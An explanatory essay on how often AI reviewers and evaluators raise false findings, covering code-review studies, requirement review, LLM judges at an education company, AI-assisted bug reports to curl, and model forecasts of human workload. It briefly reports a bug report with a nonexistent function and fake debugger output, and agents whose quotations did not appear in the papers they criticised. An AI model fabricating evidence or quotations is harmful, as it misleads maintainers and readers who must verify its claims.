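The hotel figures probably make the experts look worse than they were. A single inspecting team reported 30 of the 34 unconfirmed problems, and a single user-testing team reported 24 of the 39 "missed" ones. Lauesen and Musgrove found no significant difference between the two methods once they allowed for chance. The experts could also try out the site, because it was already in use. Lauesen and Musgrove estimate that about half of experts' predictions are false when the experts have only an early mock-up, and a language model with a few screenshots is closer to that position.

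Requiring analysts to give reasons may also help. When Cockton and colleagues had analysts explain how they found each problem and justify the ones they dropped, 50% of the predictions were correct, compared with 31% in their earlier study. (The 31% figure implies slightly more false predictions than the 65% in the original paper.) In a repeat of the experiment, between 48% and 63% were correct. However, these analysts inspected a transport website, while those in the earlier study inspected a drawing editor, so the new report form may not explain all of the improvement.

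### Falsification testing

Nielsen's defense of heuristic evaluation, that an unconfirmed problem may still be real, is reasonable after an ordinary user test, in which people may never go near the feature in question. Woolrych, Cockton and Hindmarch (2004), in *Falsification testing for usability inspection method assessment*, answer it by designing the test around the predictions:

1. The researchers merge the analysts' predictions into one list, taking care not to change what any of them claims.
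2. For each prediction, they work out what difficulty users should have if it is correct.
3. They write tasks that bring users to the suspected feature under the conditions in which the difficulty should occur. One task can cover several predictions.
4. Users carry out these fixed tasks while the researchers look for the predicted difficulties.
5. A prediction counts as a hit if the difficulty appears and as a false positive if it doesn't.

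In the PowerPoint study, analysts predicted that users would have trouble with shapes that had no fill. These looked the same as shapes filled with white, but users had to select and move them differently. In the test, users therefore had to draw a box around several objects, set it to "no fill" so that everything underneath stayed visible, and then move it. They couldn't do this without handling an unfilled shape, so if they had no trouble, that would be good evidence against the prediction.

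Another prediction was that users would not have enough time to read error messages, which stayed on screen for five seconds. The researchers designed no task to produce an error message and relied on errors coming up as people worked. If nobody made an error, or if the only messages that appeared were short, the lack of complaints would not refute the prediction. Researchers can refute a prediction only if users met the feature under the predicted conditions and observers would have noticed the difficulty.

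The method checks precision but not recall. It can show that a predicted problem is a false alarm, but users can do only what the tasks require, so a problem nobody predicted may never come up.

To apply the method to the expense form, the critic first has to define "overwhelms" as something a test can measure. Suppose the critic predicts that new employees will leave required fields blank and will report a workload at least ten points higher than with the step-by-step version. The company could give them a trip with a hotel bill in yen, two taxi receipts and a dinner to divide between projects, which would require most of the 28 fields. If they fill in everything correctly and the results are precise enough to rule out a ten-point difference, the prediction is false for new employees with this kind of claim. A result that is "not significant" would not be enough to show this, because a small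 test can easily miss a difference of that size.

### Small tests, rare problems and different readings

User tests often involve only a handful of people. In *Sale Must End*, Cockton and Woolrych describe a test with 12 users in which different selections of six would have given very different impressions of which problems existed and how serious they were. If a difficulty affects a share p of users, the chance that none of n test users will have it is

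(1 − p)ⁿ

If a difficulty affects one user in ten, the chance that a test misses it because no participant has it is 59% with five users and 28% with 12. It takes 29 users to bring that chance below 5%. If none of the 12 users in a test has the predicted difficulty, the company can be 95% confident only that it affects fewer than about 22% of such users. Anyone who reports that a test refuted a prediction should therefore state how common a difficulty the test could have ruled out.

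User tests are a poor way to dismiss rare but serious faults. If the form occasionally sends a refund to the wrong bank account, the company should fix it even if 100 test users never see it happen, and a failing software test would be better evidence of the fault. User tests are better suited to claims about load. A critic who writes that a form "overwhelms users" is presumably talking about the typical employee, and a moderately large test can check that claim.

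Analysts can also interpret the same session differently, much as human evaluators disagree when they inspect an interface. One might see a ten-second pause as confusion and another as careful reading. Falsification testing reduces this problem because the analysts know in advance which difficulty to look for. For the expense form, they could agree that a blank required field counts as a difficulty and a pause does not, and two of them could then judge the recordings separately. Difficulties that are harder to define would still require judgment.

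Measuring people's load can also interfere with their work. Lepine and colleagues estimated load from transcripts because repeated questionnaires would have interrupted professionals during a task lasting several hours. They describe their estimates as proxies for load. An expense claim takes only a few minutes, so the company could hand out a questionnaire at the end.

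## How often findings are false and what false findings cost

Suppose an AI system produces 100,000 outputs, 100 of which are faulty. An evaluator flags all 100 faulty outputs but also wrongly flags 1% of the 99,900 sound ones, or 999 outputs. Only 100 of its 1,099 flags are correct, so its precision is about 9%.

The general formula is

Precision = (p × r) ÷ (p × r + (1 − p) × f)

Here p is the share of outputs that are faulty, r is the evaluator's recall, and f is its false-alarm rate, the share of sound outputs that it flags. With the same recall and false-alarm rate, precision would be 92% if a tenth of the outputs were faulty and 99% if half were. Researchers often test evaluators on material that is half faulty, so high precision in such a test is weak evidence of how well an evaluator will do where faults are rare. In the first example, the false-alarm rate would have to fall from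 1% to 0.1% for even half of the flags to be correct.

The share of findings that are false also grows when a model reviews one system repeatedly, even if the model gets no worse. As the company repairs its expense form, fewer real defects remain for the model to find.

### Correct programs that models rejected

Jin and Chen could measure false alarms directly, because they gave the models both a correct and a buggy program for each of more than 700 tasks. On HumanEval, a widely used set of 164 programming tasks, three of their five models rejected these shares of the correct programs:

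| What the prompt asked for | GPT-4o | Claude 4.5 Sonnet | Gemini 2.0 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verdict only | 26.2% | 26.2% | 25.6% |
| Verdict and explanation | 58.5% | 34.1% | 23.2% |
| Verdict, explanation and corrected code | 73.2% | 36.0% | 34.1% |

The longest prompt reduced the number of buggy programs GPT-4o accepted from four to none, but raised the number of correct programs it rejected from 43 to 120. Jin and Chen think that asking for a fix encourages models to find fault. The prompt's wording may also have contributed, because two of its three steps applied only if the model had answered "no".

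Half of the programs in this test were buggy, and GPT-4o's rejections were right 79% of the time with the shortest prompt and 58% with the longest. If only 5% of a company's programs were buggy, the same error rates would mean that rejections were right only 16% and 7% of the time, respectively.

Some of the rejections may be defensible. Jin and Chen acknowledge that a requirement can allow more than one behavior, while the reference program implements only one. The models are also outdated, as the newest, Claude 4.5 Sonnet, came out in September 2025. The longer prompts affected it much less than they affected GPT-4o, but it rejected just as many correct programs when it gave only a verdict.

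Of the rationales for these false rejections, 48% alleged faulty logic in general terms, 14% relied on a requirement that nobody had stated, 13% alleged a mistake at a boundary (such as "less than" where the code needed "less than or equal to"), and 12% misread the requirement. Complaints about style or speed were rare. It takes a developer more work to dismiss an alleged logic error than a complaint about variable names.

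Some false rejections are easy to spot because the explanation contradicts the verdict. GPT-4o contradicted itself this way in 61 cases, and in 93% of them it rejected a program and then explained why the program was correct. Running the model's proposed fix exposes other false rejections, as a later section explains.

Even when the models rejected a buggy program, they identified the symptom correctly more often than the cause. Jin and Chen had GPT-4o compare the models' explanations with the known faults. Depending on the model and the test set, the explanations matched the symptom in 91% to 100% of cases, but matched the type of fault in only 38% to 75%.

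That gap probably overstates the problem. The symptoms came in a few broad categories, such as "incorrect output", which is hard to miss when a program returns a wrong answer. Some mismatches also concern only the name of the fault. In one example, a loop for counting digits stopped when the number reached 12 instead of 0. The model described the fault as missing logic, while the answer key listed it as a wrong value, but the model also pointed to the faulty condition and gave the correct one, so a developer could have repaired the program from its explanation.

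### False alarms by criterion

More recent models still raised false alarms in a task closer to reviewing a document. In *Two Truths and A Lie?*, Shefa, Salado and colleagues (2026) tested ten models on engineering requirements, which state what a system must do. The main set had 13 requirements for a small robotic arm on the International Space Station. Three of the researchers separately judged each requirement against a professional body's quality criteria, then discussed their disagreements and agreed on an answer key.

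Claude Opus 4.7, which Anthropic released in April 2026, reviewed the set 100 times. In the median run it found 33% of the issues and had a false-alarm rate of 11%. (The paper's abstract gives 47% for the issues found, but that is GPT-5's figure.) Median precision, the share of reported issues that were real, was only 48%, because there were nearly three times as many chances to raise a false alarm as there were real issues.

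The results differed widely by criterion. The published rates imply the following counts for a typical run:

| Criterion | Real issues found | Sound requirements wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Conforming (follows the agreed writing style) | 5 of 10 | 2 of 3 (67%) |
| Unambiguous | 2 of 4 | 3 of 9 (33%) |
| Singular (states only one thing) | 1 of 2 | 2 of 11 (18%) |
| Necessary | 0 of 1 | 2 of 12 (17%) |
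| Complete | 1 of 2 | 1 of 11 (9%) |
| Appropriate (has the right level of detail) | 1 of 2 | 0 of 11 |
| Correct (reflects the need behind it) | 1 of 9 | 0 of 4 |

Someone deciding whether to believe a complaint needs to know what share of such complaints are true, which the false-alarm rate doesn't measure. Shefa and colleagues single out writing style as the criterion with the worst false-alarm rate, but about five of every seven style complaints were true, because ten of the 13 requirements did break the style rules. For "singular", the false-alarm rate was much lower, yet only about one complaint in three was true.

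Claude Opus 4.7 raised no false alarms on "correct" because it hardly ever flagged a requirement as incorrect, and it missed eight of the nine that were. There were also so few requirements that one different judgment by the researchers could change some of these rates a lot; the rate for style is based on only three.

Newer models were not consistently better. Among Anthropic's models, median precision rose from 8% for Claude Opus 4.1 to 48% for Claude Opus 4.7, with a dip in between. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 found fewer of the issues than GPT-5, which is eight months older, and had about the same false-alarm rate (25%, compared with 24% for GPT-5).

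The quality of the material made a larger difference. Shefa and colleagues also used 20 requirements that engineering students had written in 20 minutes, which had many more faults. GPT-5's precision was 39% on the space station set, but its other scores imply about 97% on the students' work. The larger number of faults explains part of the gap. GPT-5 also wrongly flagged only 3% of the sound cases in the students' set, perhaps because good and bad were easier to tell apart. A company that tests a reviewer on its worst forms could therefore get a much larger share of false findings when it moves on to its good ones.

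### Findings that the answer key lacks

In all these figures, a finding counts as false if it doesn't appear in the answer key. *Tree-of-Concerns* (2026) gives evidence that this can be very unfair to a critic. It describes a system in which five AI agents criticize a machine-learning paper, each from one angle, such as experimental method or fairness. Another agent defends the paper, and a moderator decides which criticisms to keep.

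The answer key consisted of weaknesses that peer reviewers or later papers had pointed out and that the paper itself didn't acknowledge. A language model decided whether a criticism matched an entry. By this measure the system's precision was 40.3%, on 100 papers. Its developers then took 100 of the criticisms that had matched nothing and sorted them by hand:

| Type of unmatched criticism | Number |
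|---|---|
| Correct, but more specific than the entry in the key | 40 |
| Plausible, but no reviewer or later paper had mentioned it | 27 |
| Already acknowledged in the paper | 20 |
| Incorrect | 13 |

For example, a critic might object that a paper omits a particular comparison, while the key contains only the broader complaint that the paper makes too few comparisons. If the sample is typical, about 80% of the system's criticisms were valid and new, which is twice the measured precision, and about 8% were factually wrong.

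That estimate is probably too generous, since the developers graded their own system. They acknowledge the risk of bias, particularly for the 27 plausible criticisms. The estimate has some support from two people who had not worked on the system and two language models, who rated criticisms without knowing which method had produced them. The system's criticisms averaged 4.3 out of 5 for validity, compared with 3.2 for those from a single simple prompt.

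Even the valid criticisms could take effort to check. The agents had instructions to support each criticism with a quotation and never to invent one, but only 320 of 519 quotations appeared word for word in the papers. The developers attribute this to agents combining several passages, though a reader who searches for such a quotation still won't find it. The agents also received at most 12,000 characters of each paper, only a few pages, so they could easily report something as missing that appeared later in the paper. The 13 incorrect criticisms included complaints that comparisons were missing when they were in the supplementary tables.

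An incomplete answer key is a good reason to have an independent person check a sample of the unmatched findings, but not to assume that most of them are valid, because that person may find that many are false.

### How MagicSchool reduced its false flags

MagicSchool sells AI tools to schools, including lesson planners and chatbots for students. It uses LLM judges to look for problems in the tools' answers, with a separate evaluator for each type of problem, and sends flagged answers to human analysts. *When Evaluators Cry Wolf* (Rohlfs, Vergara Bosse and colleagues, 2026) reports that a second model re-examined all 140,000 flags from six months of operation and failed to corroborate 94% of them.

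This shows that analysts had little reason to trust any single flag, but it doesn't prove that 94% of the flags were false, because a second model can be wrong too. On another occasion, a vendor upgraded the model behind the factual-accuracy evaluator, and the share of answers that passed fell from 97% to 11% in a day. Staff had to investigate before they could conclude that the evaluator had changed, not the answers.

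The company made three changes to 21 evaluators:

1. Many evaluators now judge an answer up to five times, with the same model and rubric, and flag it only if every run fails it. The first pass ends the process, so most answers need only one run. Answers with mixed verdicts go on a separate, less urgent list.
2. Staff chose the model for each evaluator separately. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did best on many judgments about tone and teaching, and GPT-5.4 on mathematics and structure.
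3. Staff rewrote most of the rubrics so that only clear failures count. Depending on the evaluator, a problem now has to be unambiguous or dominate the answer, and a single item on a checklist is no longer enough to fail it.

The rubric for excessive praise shows how much the third change could involve. Previously, the evaluator flagged any answer with three phrases of praise close together, even warm feedback that also contained specific corrections. The new rubric requires at least five such phrases, excess that is obvious on a first careful reading, and praise that crowds out the educational content. A judge that has to search sentence by sentence to find five phrases must pass the answer.

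Staff compared the old and new evaluators on 2,482 artificial test cases:

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Flags | 4,002 | 88 |
| True flags | 24 | 43 |
| Precision | 0.6% | 48.9% |
| Share of cases flagged as "shallow" | 54.71% | 0.12% |

Rohlfs and colleagues did not test the three changes separately, but their records suggest that the rubrics caused most of the improvement. Repetition alone did less. For three evaluators, going from one run to three cut flags by only about 40%. If the false flags had been random slips, requiring three failures in a row would have removed nearly all of them, so most must have been mistakes that the model repeated.

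"Shallow" flags fell from more than half of the cases to three, partly because the company changed the definition. An answer that lacked some depth might have deserved the label under the old rubric, but the company decided that only clear and pervasive shallowness was worth an analyst's time. The expense company would likewise have to decide how bad a form must be before a model may report that it "overwhelms users".

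The two precision figures are also not strictly comparable. People checked all 88 later flags. For the 4,002 earlier flags, staff first used fixed rules to discard those whose reasoning contradicted the verdict and to group common spurious complaints, and then people assessed the rest. If the rules discarded some real problems, the old evaluators' precision was higher than 0.6%. Staff also chose the new settings using the same test cases, so precision may be lower on new material.

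The paper is inconsistent about which flags were true. The main text describes the 20 flags for incomplete answers as false, but a table caption describes them as true. The main text must be right, because another 30 flags, for malformed or cut-off answers, were all true, and adding 20 would exceed the total of 43 true flags. Those 30 also account for most of the new system's success, though anyone can see when an answer stops in the middle of a sentence. Of the other 58 flags, only 13 (22%) were true.

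To check that the evaluators hadn't become too lenient, staff put together 570 artificial answers with severe problems, such as one that ignores a student's disclosure of self-harm. For most types of problem, they prompted a language model to produce the bad answers, and people reviewed every answer in the set. The new evaluators caught all 570. Before the changes, the weakest evaluator had caught 73% of its cases. But staff had removed every borderline case from the set, so the result doesn't show how many moderate problems the new evaluators miss. Some evaluators were also tested on very few cases, and one that catches 12 out of 12 could still miss about a quarter of similar problems.

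The company accepts this risk because the evaluators don't decide what students see. A separate system alerts teachers to worrying messages in real time, and Rohlfs and colleagues warn that requiring every run to agree would be wrong for that system. They also failed to fix five broader evaluators, which check whether an answer follows all of its instructions. The best versions still flagged 2% to 21% of the test cases.

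### What false reports cost curl's maintainers

MagicSchool could rewrite its evaluators, but the maintainers of curl cannot control the models that other people use to look for security flaws in their program, and they still have to assess the reports. Daniel Stenberg, curl's founder and lead developer, has published figures on these reports for years in blog posts collected under *Tag Archives: bug bounty*.

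In 2019, curl began offering money for reports of security vulnerabilities. About 15% of the first 477 reports described real vulnerabilities, another 19% described ordinary bugs, and 65% described neither. In 2025, the share describing real vulnerabilities fell below 5%. As far as the maintainers could tell, AI explained only part of the decline. In July 2025, curl maintainer Daniel Stenberg estimated that about 20% of submissions were obviously AI-generated junk. The other reports had also become worse, and he suspected that AI had misled many of the people who wrote them too.

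Stenberg observed that the worst reports do little harm, because the team can dismiss them in minutes. Long, well-written reports take much more time. *Open source security in spite of AI* (Brockmeier, 2026) recounts one of his examples, a May 2025 report of an attack on curl's handling of HTTP/3, a protocol for transferring web data. The report included a demonstration of the attack and debugger output, but the supposedly vulnerable function did not exist in curl and the debugger output was fake. Evidence attached to a finding is therefore worth little until somebody has tried to reproduce it.

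According to Stenberg, each report takes three or four people between half an hour and three hours each. Suppose three people spend half an hour on every report that turns out not to be a vulnerability. For each real vulnerability, they spend a combined 28.5 hours on false reports if 5% of reports are real, and 8.5 hours if 15% are. Some of curl's maintainers have only about three hours a week for the project, so one convincing false report can use up all of that time.

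In *The end of the curl bug-bounty* (2026), Stenberg announced that curl's bug-bounty payments would stop at the end of January. Early figures suggested that this made little difference, but the reports improved markedly from March. *High-Quality Chaos* (Stenberg, 2026) says that by April the share of real vulnerabilities had recovered to 15% or 16%, even though almost every report now involved AI. Maintainers of many other projects, including Firefox and the Linux kernel, told Stenberg they had seen the same trend. This suggests that better AI tools, or people using them better, did more to improve the reports than ending curl's payments did.

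The recovery did not reduce the team's workload. Reports were arriving at about twice the 2025 rate, so the team was receiving nearly 80% more that were not vulnerabilities, although more of these now described ordinary bugs.

In May 2026, curl's maintainers received a report produced by running Mythos on curl's 178,000 lines of code. Anthropic had at first withheld the model from general release because of its skill at finding security flaws. According to a post by Stenberg, published with *curl up 2026 summary* (2026), the security team spent several hours checking the report's five "confirmed" vulnerabilities. The team accepted one, of low severity, and classed another as an ordinary bug. The other three were false positives, because they concerned limitations that curl's documentation already describes.

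The same report listed about 20 bugs that Mythos did not classify as vulnerabilities, and hardly any of those were false. Mythos was evidently much better at finding bugs than at judging whether they were security risks, which depends partly on what curl's developers promise its users. Five findings are too few for a general error rate, and curl was an unusually hard test because other AI tools had already led to between 200 and 300 fixes in the preceding months, leaving few easy vulnerabilities. The label "confirmed" meant only that the model had confirmed its own finding.

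True findings also take time to handle. For each real vulnerability, the curl team has to write a patch, work out when the flaw first appeared and publish an explanation. In *curl up 2026 summary*, Stenberg describes spending almost every working day on security reports and worrying about colleagues' health, at a time when the reports were better than ever. *All posts by Daniel Stenberg* discusses another batch of 45 AI findings, of which 41 identified a real problem. Most were trivial, and users had never run into them. Stenberg wrote that curl might reconsider taking part if the findings stayed that minor.

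## Whether a model can judge human workload without users

If a model could predict how demanding the expense form would feel to employees, the company could avoid much of the effort of testing it on them. In September 2026, Kuo and colleagues tested this by comparing a model's predictions with the NASA-TLX workload ratings given by people who had done the same tasks.

### The tasks and the forecasts

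Kuo and colleagues recruited 162 people online and assigned 54 to each of three tasks. In the email task, people wrote a message using details from an attached document. In the website task, they bought certain items from a mock online shop. In the conversation task, they solved a mystery by asking a chatbot for files, one at a time.

Everyone did a baseline version of their task and two harder versions. One made the task itself more complex, to raise intrinsic load, and the other presented it badly, to raise extraneous load:

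| Task | More complex version | Badly presented version |
|---|---|---|
| Email | The attachment covers several groups of interns, and the writer has to pick out the details for one of them | The attachment is a wall of text with asides about carpets and an executive's golf game |
| Website | One item is available only as a set, and shoppers have to verify an address and sign up before they can pay | Item names appear only when the cursor is over the picture, and a separate guide explains what "Size 1" means |
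| Conversation | The files' ID numbers keep changing, and the chatbot inserts advertisements | The chatbot restates every request and repeats the main points of every file |

Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro then forecast the ratings by four methods. The prompt told the model either to answer as an AI estimating a typical person's workload or to imagine being that person. Under each prompt, the model either only read about the task or did it first. When it only read, it received the website's code and the chatbot's instructions. When it did the task, it wrote the email, clicked through the shop using screenshots, or questioned the chatbot. Each method produced 54 forecasts for every version of every task, to match the number of people.

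The human averages may be a little low. Kuo and colleagues excluded 26 submissions for lack of effort, and one of their criteria was buying the wrong items in more than one version of the shop. This criterion could also have excluded people who tried hard but found the shop especially difficult.

### Where the forecasts matched people's ratings

Every method gave both harder versions higher workload ratings than the baseline in all three tasks, as people did on average. The model's explanations also identified most of the deliberate changes, including the irrelevant anecdotes in the email attachment and the chatbot's repetitive summaries.

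The table shows the total of the six ratings, out of 600. The model's figures come from the method with the highest correlation with people's ratings, in which it imagined being a person and did the task:

| Task | Rated by | Baseline | More complex | Badly presented |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Email | People | 287.9 | 317.6 | 308.4 |
| Email | Model | 57.2 | 92.2 | 111.5 |
| Website | People | 121.7 | 158.4 | 200.7 |
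| Website | Model | 118.8 | 184.7 | 150.3 |
| Conversation | People | 276.5 | 344.9 | 314.4 |
| Conversation | Model | 102.2 | 137.9 | 133.2 |

On the website task, people found the badly presented shop clearly harder than the more complex one, but all four methods ranked the more complex one as harder. People's ratings of the two harder versions differed significantly on only one other task, the conversation task. There, the method in the table ranked the two versions in the same order as people did, but the difference it found was not significant.

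On the email task, the model also reversed people's order for the two harder versions, but people's ratings of those versions differed by only 9.2 points, which was not statistically significant. Only 16 of the 54 people shared the model's ranking, so most people found the more complex email harder, unless many gave both versions the same total. Kuo and colleagues repeated the email task with Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.5, which also reversed the order. They didn't repeat the website task, so the clearest failure comes from a single model.

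The model's explanations never mentioned the item names that appeared only on hover, which may partly explain the website result. This can't be the whole reason, because the methods that read the website's code ranked the two versions the same way. The model also had trouble using the more complex shop. In one run it got stuck at a disabled "Sign Up" button because it missed the step of verifying the address first. For the two methods that did the task, forecasts varied about twice as much for this version as for the others, possibly because the model got stuck in only some runs.

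The forecasts were also far from people's ratings in absolute terms. Divided by six, the model's baseline score for the email task is 9.5 out of 100, compared with 48 for people. That is lower than the averages Babaei and colleagues cite for people who only had to wait. In both the email and conversation tasks, the method with the highest correlation underestimated the baseline more than the other three did.

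The model also failed to compare tasks correctly. People found the baseline email more than twice as demanding as the baseline shop, while the model rated the shop about twice as demanding as the email.

The forecasts also did not reliably show how much harder a version was. When the model only read about the more complex shop, it forecast an increase over the baseline of 174 or 197 points, depending on the persona, while people reported an increase of 37. When the model did the task with the human persona, its forecast increase fell to 66, but in the conversation task the same method forecast only about half the increase that people reported for the more complex version.

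Running the model more times would not have corrected these errors. Over 54 runs, its average email baseline was already precise, with a standard error of only 1.4 points compared with 19.1 for people, but it was about 230 points below people's average.

### What the correlation measures

In all three tasks, the model's ratings correlated most with people's when it was prompted to imagine being a person doing the task. The highest correlation was 0.834, in the conversation task. Each correlation compares 54 pairs of average ratings, one for each combination of three groups of people, three versions of the task and six scales. A high correlation can therefore come from predicting which versions are harder, or from predicting that desk work requires more thinking than physical effort.

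An invented example shows how much the second ability can contribute. Suppose people's average ratings on the six scales are 60, 10, 40, 30, 60 and 40 for the baseline. Every rating is 5 points higher for one harder version and 10 points higher for the other, which adds 30 and 60 points to the totals, much as in the study. A forecaster knows the usual pattern of the six scales but ranks the three versions in exactly the wrong order. The variance between scales is 300, the variance between versions is 16.7, and the correlation is

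r = (300 − 16.7) ÷ (300 + 16.7) ≈ 0.89

This forecaster would have a higher correlation than the best one in the study, even though it got every comparison between versions wrong. The real forecasts were better than that, since they always put the baseline lowest. But Kuo and colleagues found that the reversals in the email and website tasks held on all six scales, so the correlations for those tasks can't reflect a correct ranking of the two harder versions. It would be fairer to subtract each scale's average before calculating the correlation, or to calculate it separately for each scale, but they report neither result.

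Arthur (2026), in *Thinking effort aligns between humans and reasoning models in abductive reasoning*, gave 120 people and several models puzzles in which they had to choose the likelier explanation of events in a short story. The study compared people's response times with the number of tokens each model generated while reasoning. Long puzzles take longer to read, and length alone had a correlation of 0.669 with people's times. After Arthur removed the effect of length, the correlations between people's times and token counts ranged from 0.229 to 0.552 across seven reasoning models. Evidently, something other than length made some puzzles take more effort for both people and models.

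That result may not carry over to other tasks. *Pseudowords as probes* (2026) made the same comparison for 50 made-up words and found no general correspondence between token counts and people's response times. Response time is also only one sign of workload. The company therefore can't assume that the number of tokens a model uses to fill in the expense form indicates how hard employees will find it.

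### Calibration

Kuo and colleagues converted the model's ratings to the human scale by fitting a straight line to the model's and people's scores for each task and method. This reduced the average error substantially, but they measured the error on the same scores used to fit the line. A fitted line will usually reduce the error on those scores, even if it would not do so for a new website.

Calibration also can't correct a wrong ranking, because an upward-sloping line changes the scores but not their order. In the calibrated forecasts, the more complex shop still scores as harder than the badly presented one. A correction for one task may also be wrong for another. The model's baseline total is about 231 points below people's in the email task, but only three points below in the shop. To calibrate forecasts for its expense form, the company would first need employees' ratings of similar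 forms.

Hut and Masoero (2026), in *Can AI Agents Simulate A/B Test Outcomes?*, did apply their calibration to new data. They used past A/B tests at Amazon, in which randomly chosen groups of customers saw different versions of a marketing banner. For each test, they had AI agents play real customers, fitted a correction to those customers' behavior before the test, and applied it to the agents' predictions for the test. In 16 tests, this reduced the squared error by a factor of about 77. But most of the banners made little difference, so any correction that shrank the predictions towards zero would have helped, even if the agents couldn't tell which banner was better.

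### Choosing between two designs

Across their 67 tests, Hut and Masoero found that the uncalibrated agents correctly predicted whether the new banner would get more or fewer clicks 70% of the time. Always predicting more clicks would have been right 57% of the time. The real tests were so noisy that two runs of the same test would agree on the direction only 69% of the time. Hut and Masoero conclude that the 70% is not clear evidence that the agents could tell good banners from bad ones, partly because the agents tended to predict an increase and most of the real changes were increases.

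The order in which two designs appear in the prompt can also influence which one a model chooses. *PerceptUI* (Bougie, Ye and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 300 pairs of interface designs for which A/B tests had established a winner. GPT-5 chose the winning design 90% of the time when that design came second, but only 34% when it came first. It was right in both orders for 31% of the pairs, compared with 25% expected from random guessing. Claude Opus 4.6 did slightly worse than GPT-5.

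Training on people's answers helped. Bougie and colleagues trained a model to predict a particular person's answer to a question about an interface and to explain why that person would reject the other options. Averaged over both orders of each pair, it chose the winner 74% of the time, compared with 62% for GPT-5. They report that it was right in both orders for 44% of pairs, but success rates of 62% in one order and 86% in the other imply at least 48%.

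These studies measured clicks and similar actions, not workload. People may click on a banner because it offers a discount, even if the page is tiring. But if models have this much trouble predicting which of two designs people will act on, there is little reason to trust them, without a separate test, to predict which one people will find more demanding.

### Tasks that the model finds too easy

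Research on exams offers one explanation for forecasts that are too low. *Can LLMs Estimate Student Struggles?* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025) asked more than 20 models how difficult students would find questions from medical, English and college-admission exams. The study showed the models the correct answers and compared their forecasts with the difficulty measured from real test-takers. The average rank correlation was only 0.28. GPT-5 reached 0.34, less than the older GPT-4.1's 0.44. The forecasts clustered towards the easy end. The models also agreed more with one another than with the students' results, so a second model's agreement would be weak evidence that a forecast is right.

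The models easily answered many of the questions that students found hard. Of the hardest third of the medical questions, 70.4% were answered correctly by at least 90% of the models. Telling a model to act as a weak student typically changed its accuracy by less than one percentage point. Averaging GPT-5's ordinary forecast with forecasts it made with weak, average and strong students in mind raised its correlation to 0.47. Li and colleagues attribute this gain to averaging out noise, not to a better imitation of students.

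*Aligning LLM-Simulated and Human Examinees for Psychometric Calibration* (2026) cites a similar result by Brant and colleagues, in which ten models systematically underestimated the difficulty of a Brazilian exam with 1,031 questions. It also notes that models' estimates can preserve much of the order of difficulty on some tests but far less on others.

Simulating students worked much better in *Take Out Your Calculators* (Acquaye, Huang and colleagues, 2026). Models were poor at estimating directly how many students would solve a math question, so the researchers had each model answer as a class of students with different skill levels and counted the correct answers. The best correlations with real US students' results were 0.75, 0.76 and 0.82 for grades 4, 8 and 12.

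Acquaye and colleagues conclude that models with weaker math skills make better simulated students, because strong ones have trouble producing realistic mistakes. Google's Gemma models did best, though they solved fewer questions than some other models, which solved more than 90%. But a small Llama model was about as accurate as the largest Gemma model (81% and 83%), and its correlations were only 0.42 to 0.44. A model apparently has to get the same questions wrong as students do, not just get many wrong.

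The same problem occurs with interfaces. In *Synthetic Cognitive Walkthrough*, GPT-4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro used a language-learning app and a travel-booking app. GPT-4 completed 100% of its tasks and Gemini 97.2%, compared with 88.2% for ten people, and both models took fewer steps. The people's attempts revealed ten places where a user might get stuck, while the models' attempts together revealed three. Some of the people's mistakes came from forgetting things, which is less of a problem for a model that has the earlier steps in its context.

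When the researchers explicitly asked the models to point out possible trouble during the walkthrough, the models consistently predicted the places people had identified. Asking about single screens without the walkthrough worked less well. So a model that uses the expense form without difficulty may still be able to predict where employees will get stuck, if someone asks. But comparing its predictions with the ten known places measures only recall, and a model that warned about every screen would find all ten.

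Predicting how workload changes people's behavior is harder still. Pilli and Nallur (2026), in *Predicting Biased Human Decision-Making with Large Language Models in Conversational Settings*, had 1,648 people make a choice after a simple or a complex conversation with a chatbot. In one complex conversation, the chatbot described four musicians partly by comparison with one another and asked people to remember the details of the last one. After the complex conversations, people reported much higher mental demand, and the wording of the options influenced them more in two of the six choice problems.

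The models had to predict people's choices, not their workload. Across the six problems, Pilli and Nallur compared the effect of complex conversations on people's biases with their effect on the models' predictions. The correlation was 0.771 for GPT-4.1 when the prompt told it to be highly susceptible to biases. It was −0.771 for GPT-5 with a minimal prompt, so GPT-5's predictions tended to change in the wrong direction. The evidence is weak for the abstract's claim that the models reproduced the effect of workload on bias. Seven models with three prompts each gave 21 correlations, and only these two had p-values below 0.10, about as many as chance alone would produce.

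### Load claims that a forecast can support

The best-supported use of a forecast is to warn that a new version of a system is more demanding than the earlier one. If an update to the expense form moved the explanation of the project codes to a separate page, a model that filed the same claim with both versions would probably forecast a higher workload for the new one, and employees would probably agree.

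Even this rests on only six changes, all of which Kuo and colleagues designed to make a task harder. They didn't include a change that should make no difference, so the study can't show how often a model would raise a false alarm about a harmless update. The company could measure this by also requesting forecasts for versions of the form with, say, a different color scheme. The model should make each new forecast without seeing the old ones. In WebSim, a tool Kuo and colleagues built for web developers, the model sees the scores and comments for earlier versions before it rates the new one, which could influence its rating.

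The study doesn't support a claim that the form's workload is high in absolute terms, since the model's baseline total for the email task was only a fifth of people's. It also doesn't support choosing one redesign over another, and Kuo and colleagues warn against relying on an agent for that kind of comparison. If the company has to choose between spreading the 28 fields over seven pages and hiding most of them until an employee picks a type of expense, it should test both versions with employees. The model's explanations could help the company design that test. They identify features that might cause trouble, so the company can choose expense claims that require employees to use those features.

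## How to test whether a critique depends on the system it describes

Suppose a model reviews a company's expense form and reports clutter, missing help and high cognitive load. Before paying for a redesign, the company could ask the same model to review a few unrelated forms. If it makes the same complaints about all of them, the review reflects the model's habits more than the expense form. The complaints may still be true, since many forms are cluttered, but the company could have guessed them without a review.

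Running the review again on the same form can't show whether the model's critique depends on the form. To test that, the company has to change what the model sees, or carry out what it recommends, and check whether the result is what one would expect if the critique did depend on the form.

### Planted defects

The most direct test is to put a known fault into a system and see whether the model reports it. Xi, Rao and colleagues (2025), in *FLAWS*, did this with research papers, and also scored whether the model pointed to the right place. They planted the errors as follows:

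1. They took 623 papers accepted in 2025 by ICML, a large machine-learning conference. Peer review made it less likely that a paper already contained a serious error, which a model might report instead of the planted one.
2. A language model, either Gemini 2.5 Pro or GPT-5, listed each paper's main claims. For each claim, it rewrote one or more passages so that the claim no longer held.
3. A fresh copy of the same model removed errors that announced themselves, only restated an existing limitation or seemed too easy.
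4. Another fresh copy searched the altered paper, knowing that it contained an error that broke a claim. If it found the error, the researchers discarded that error too.

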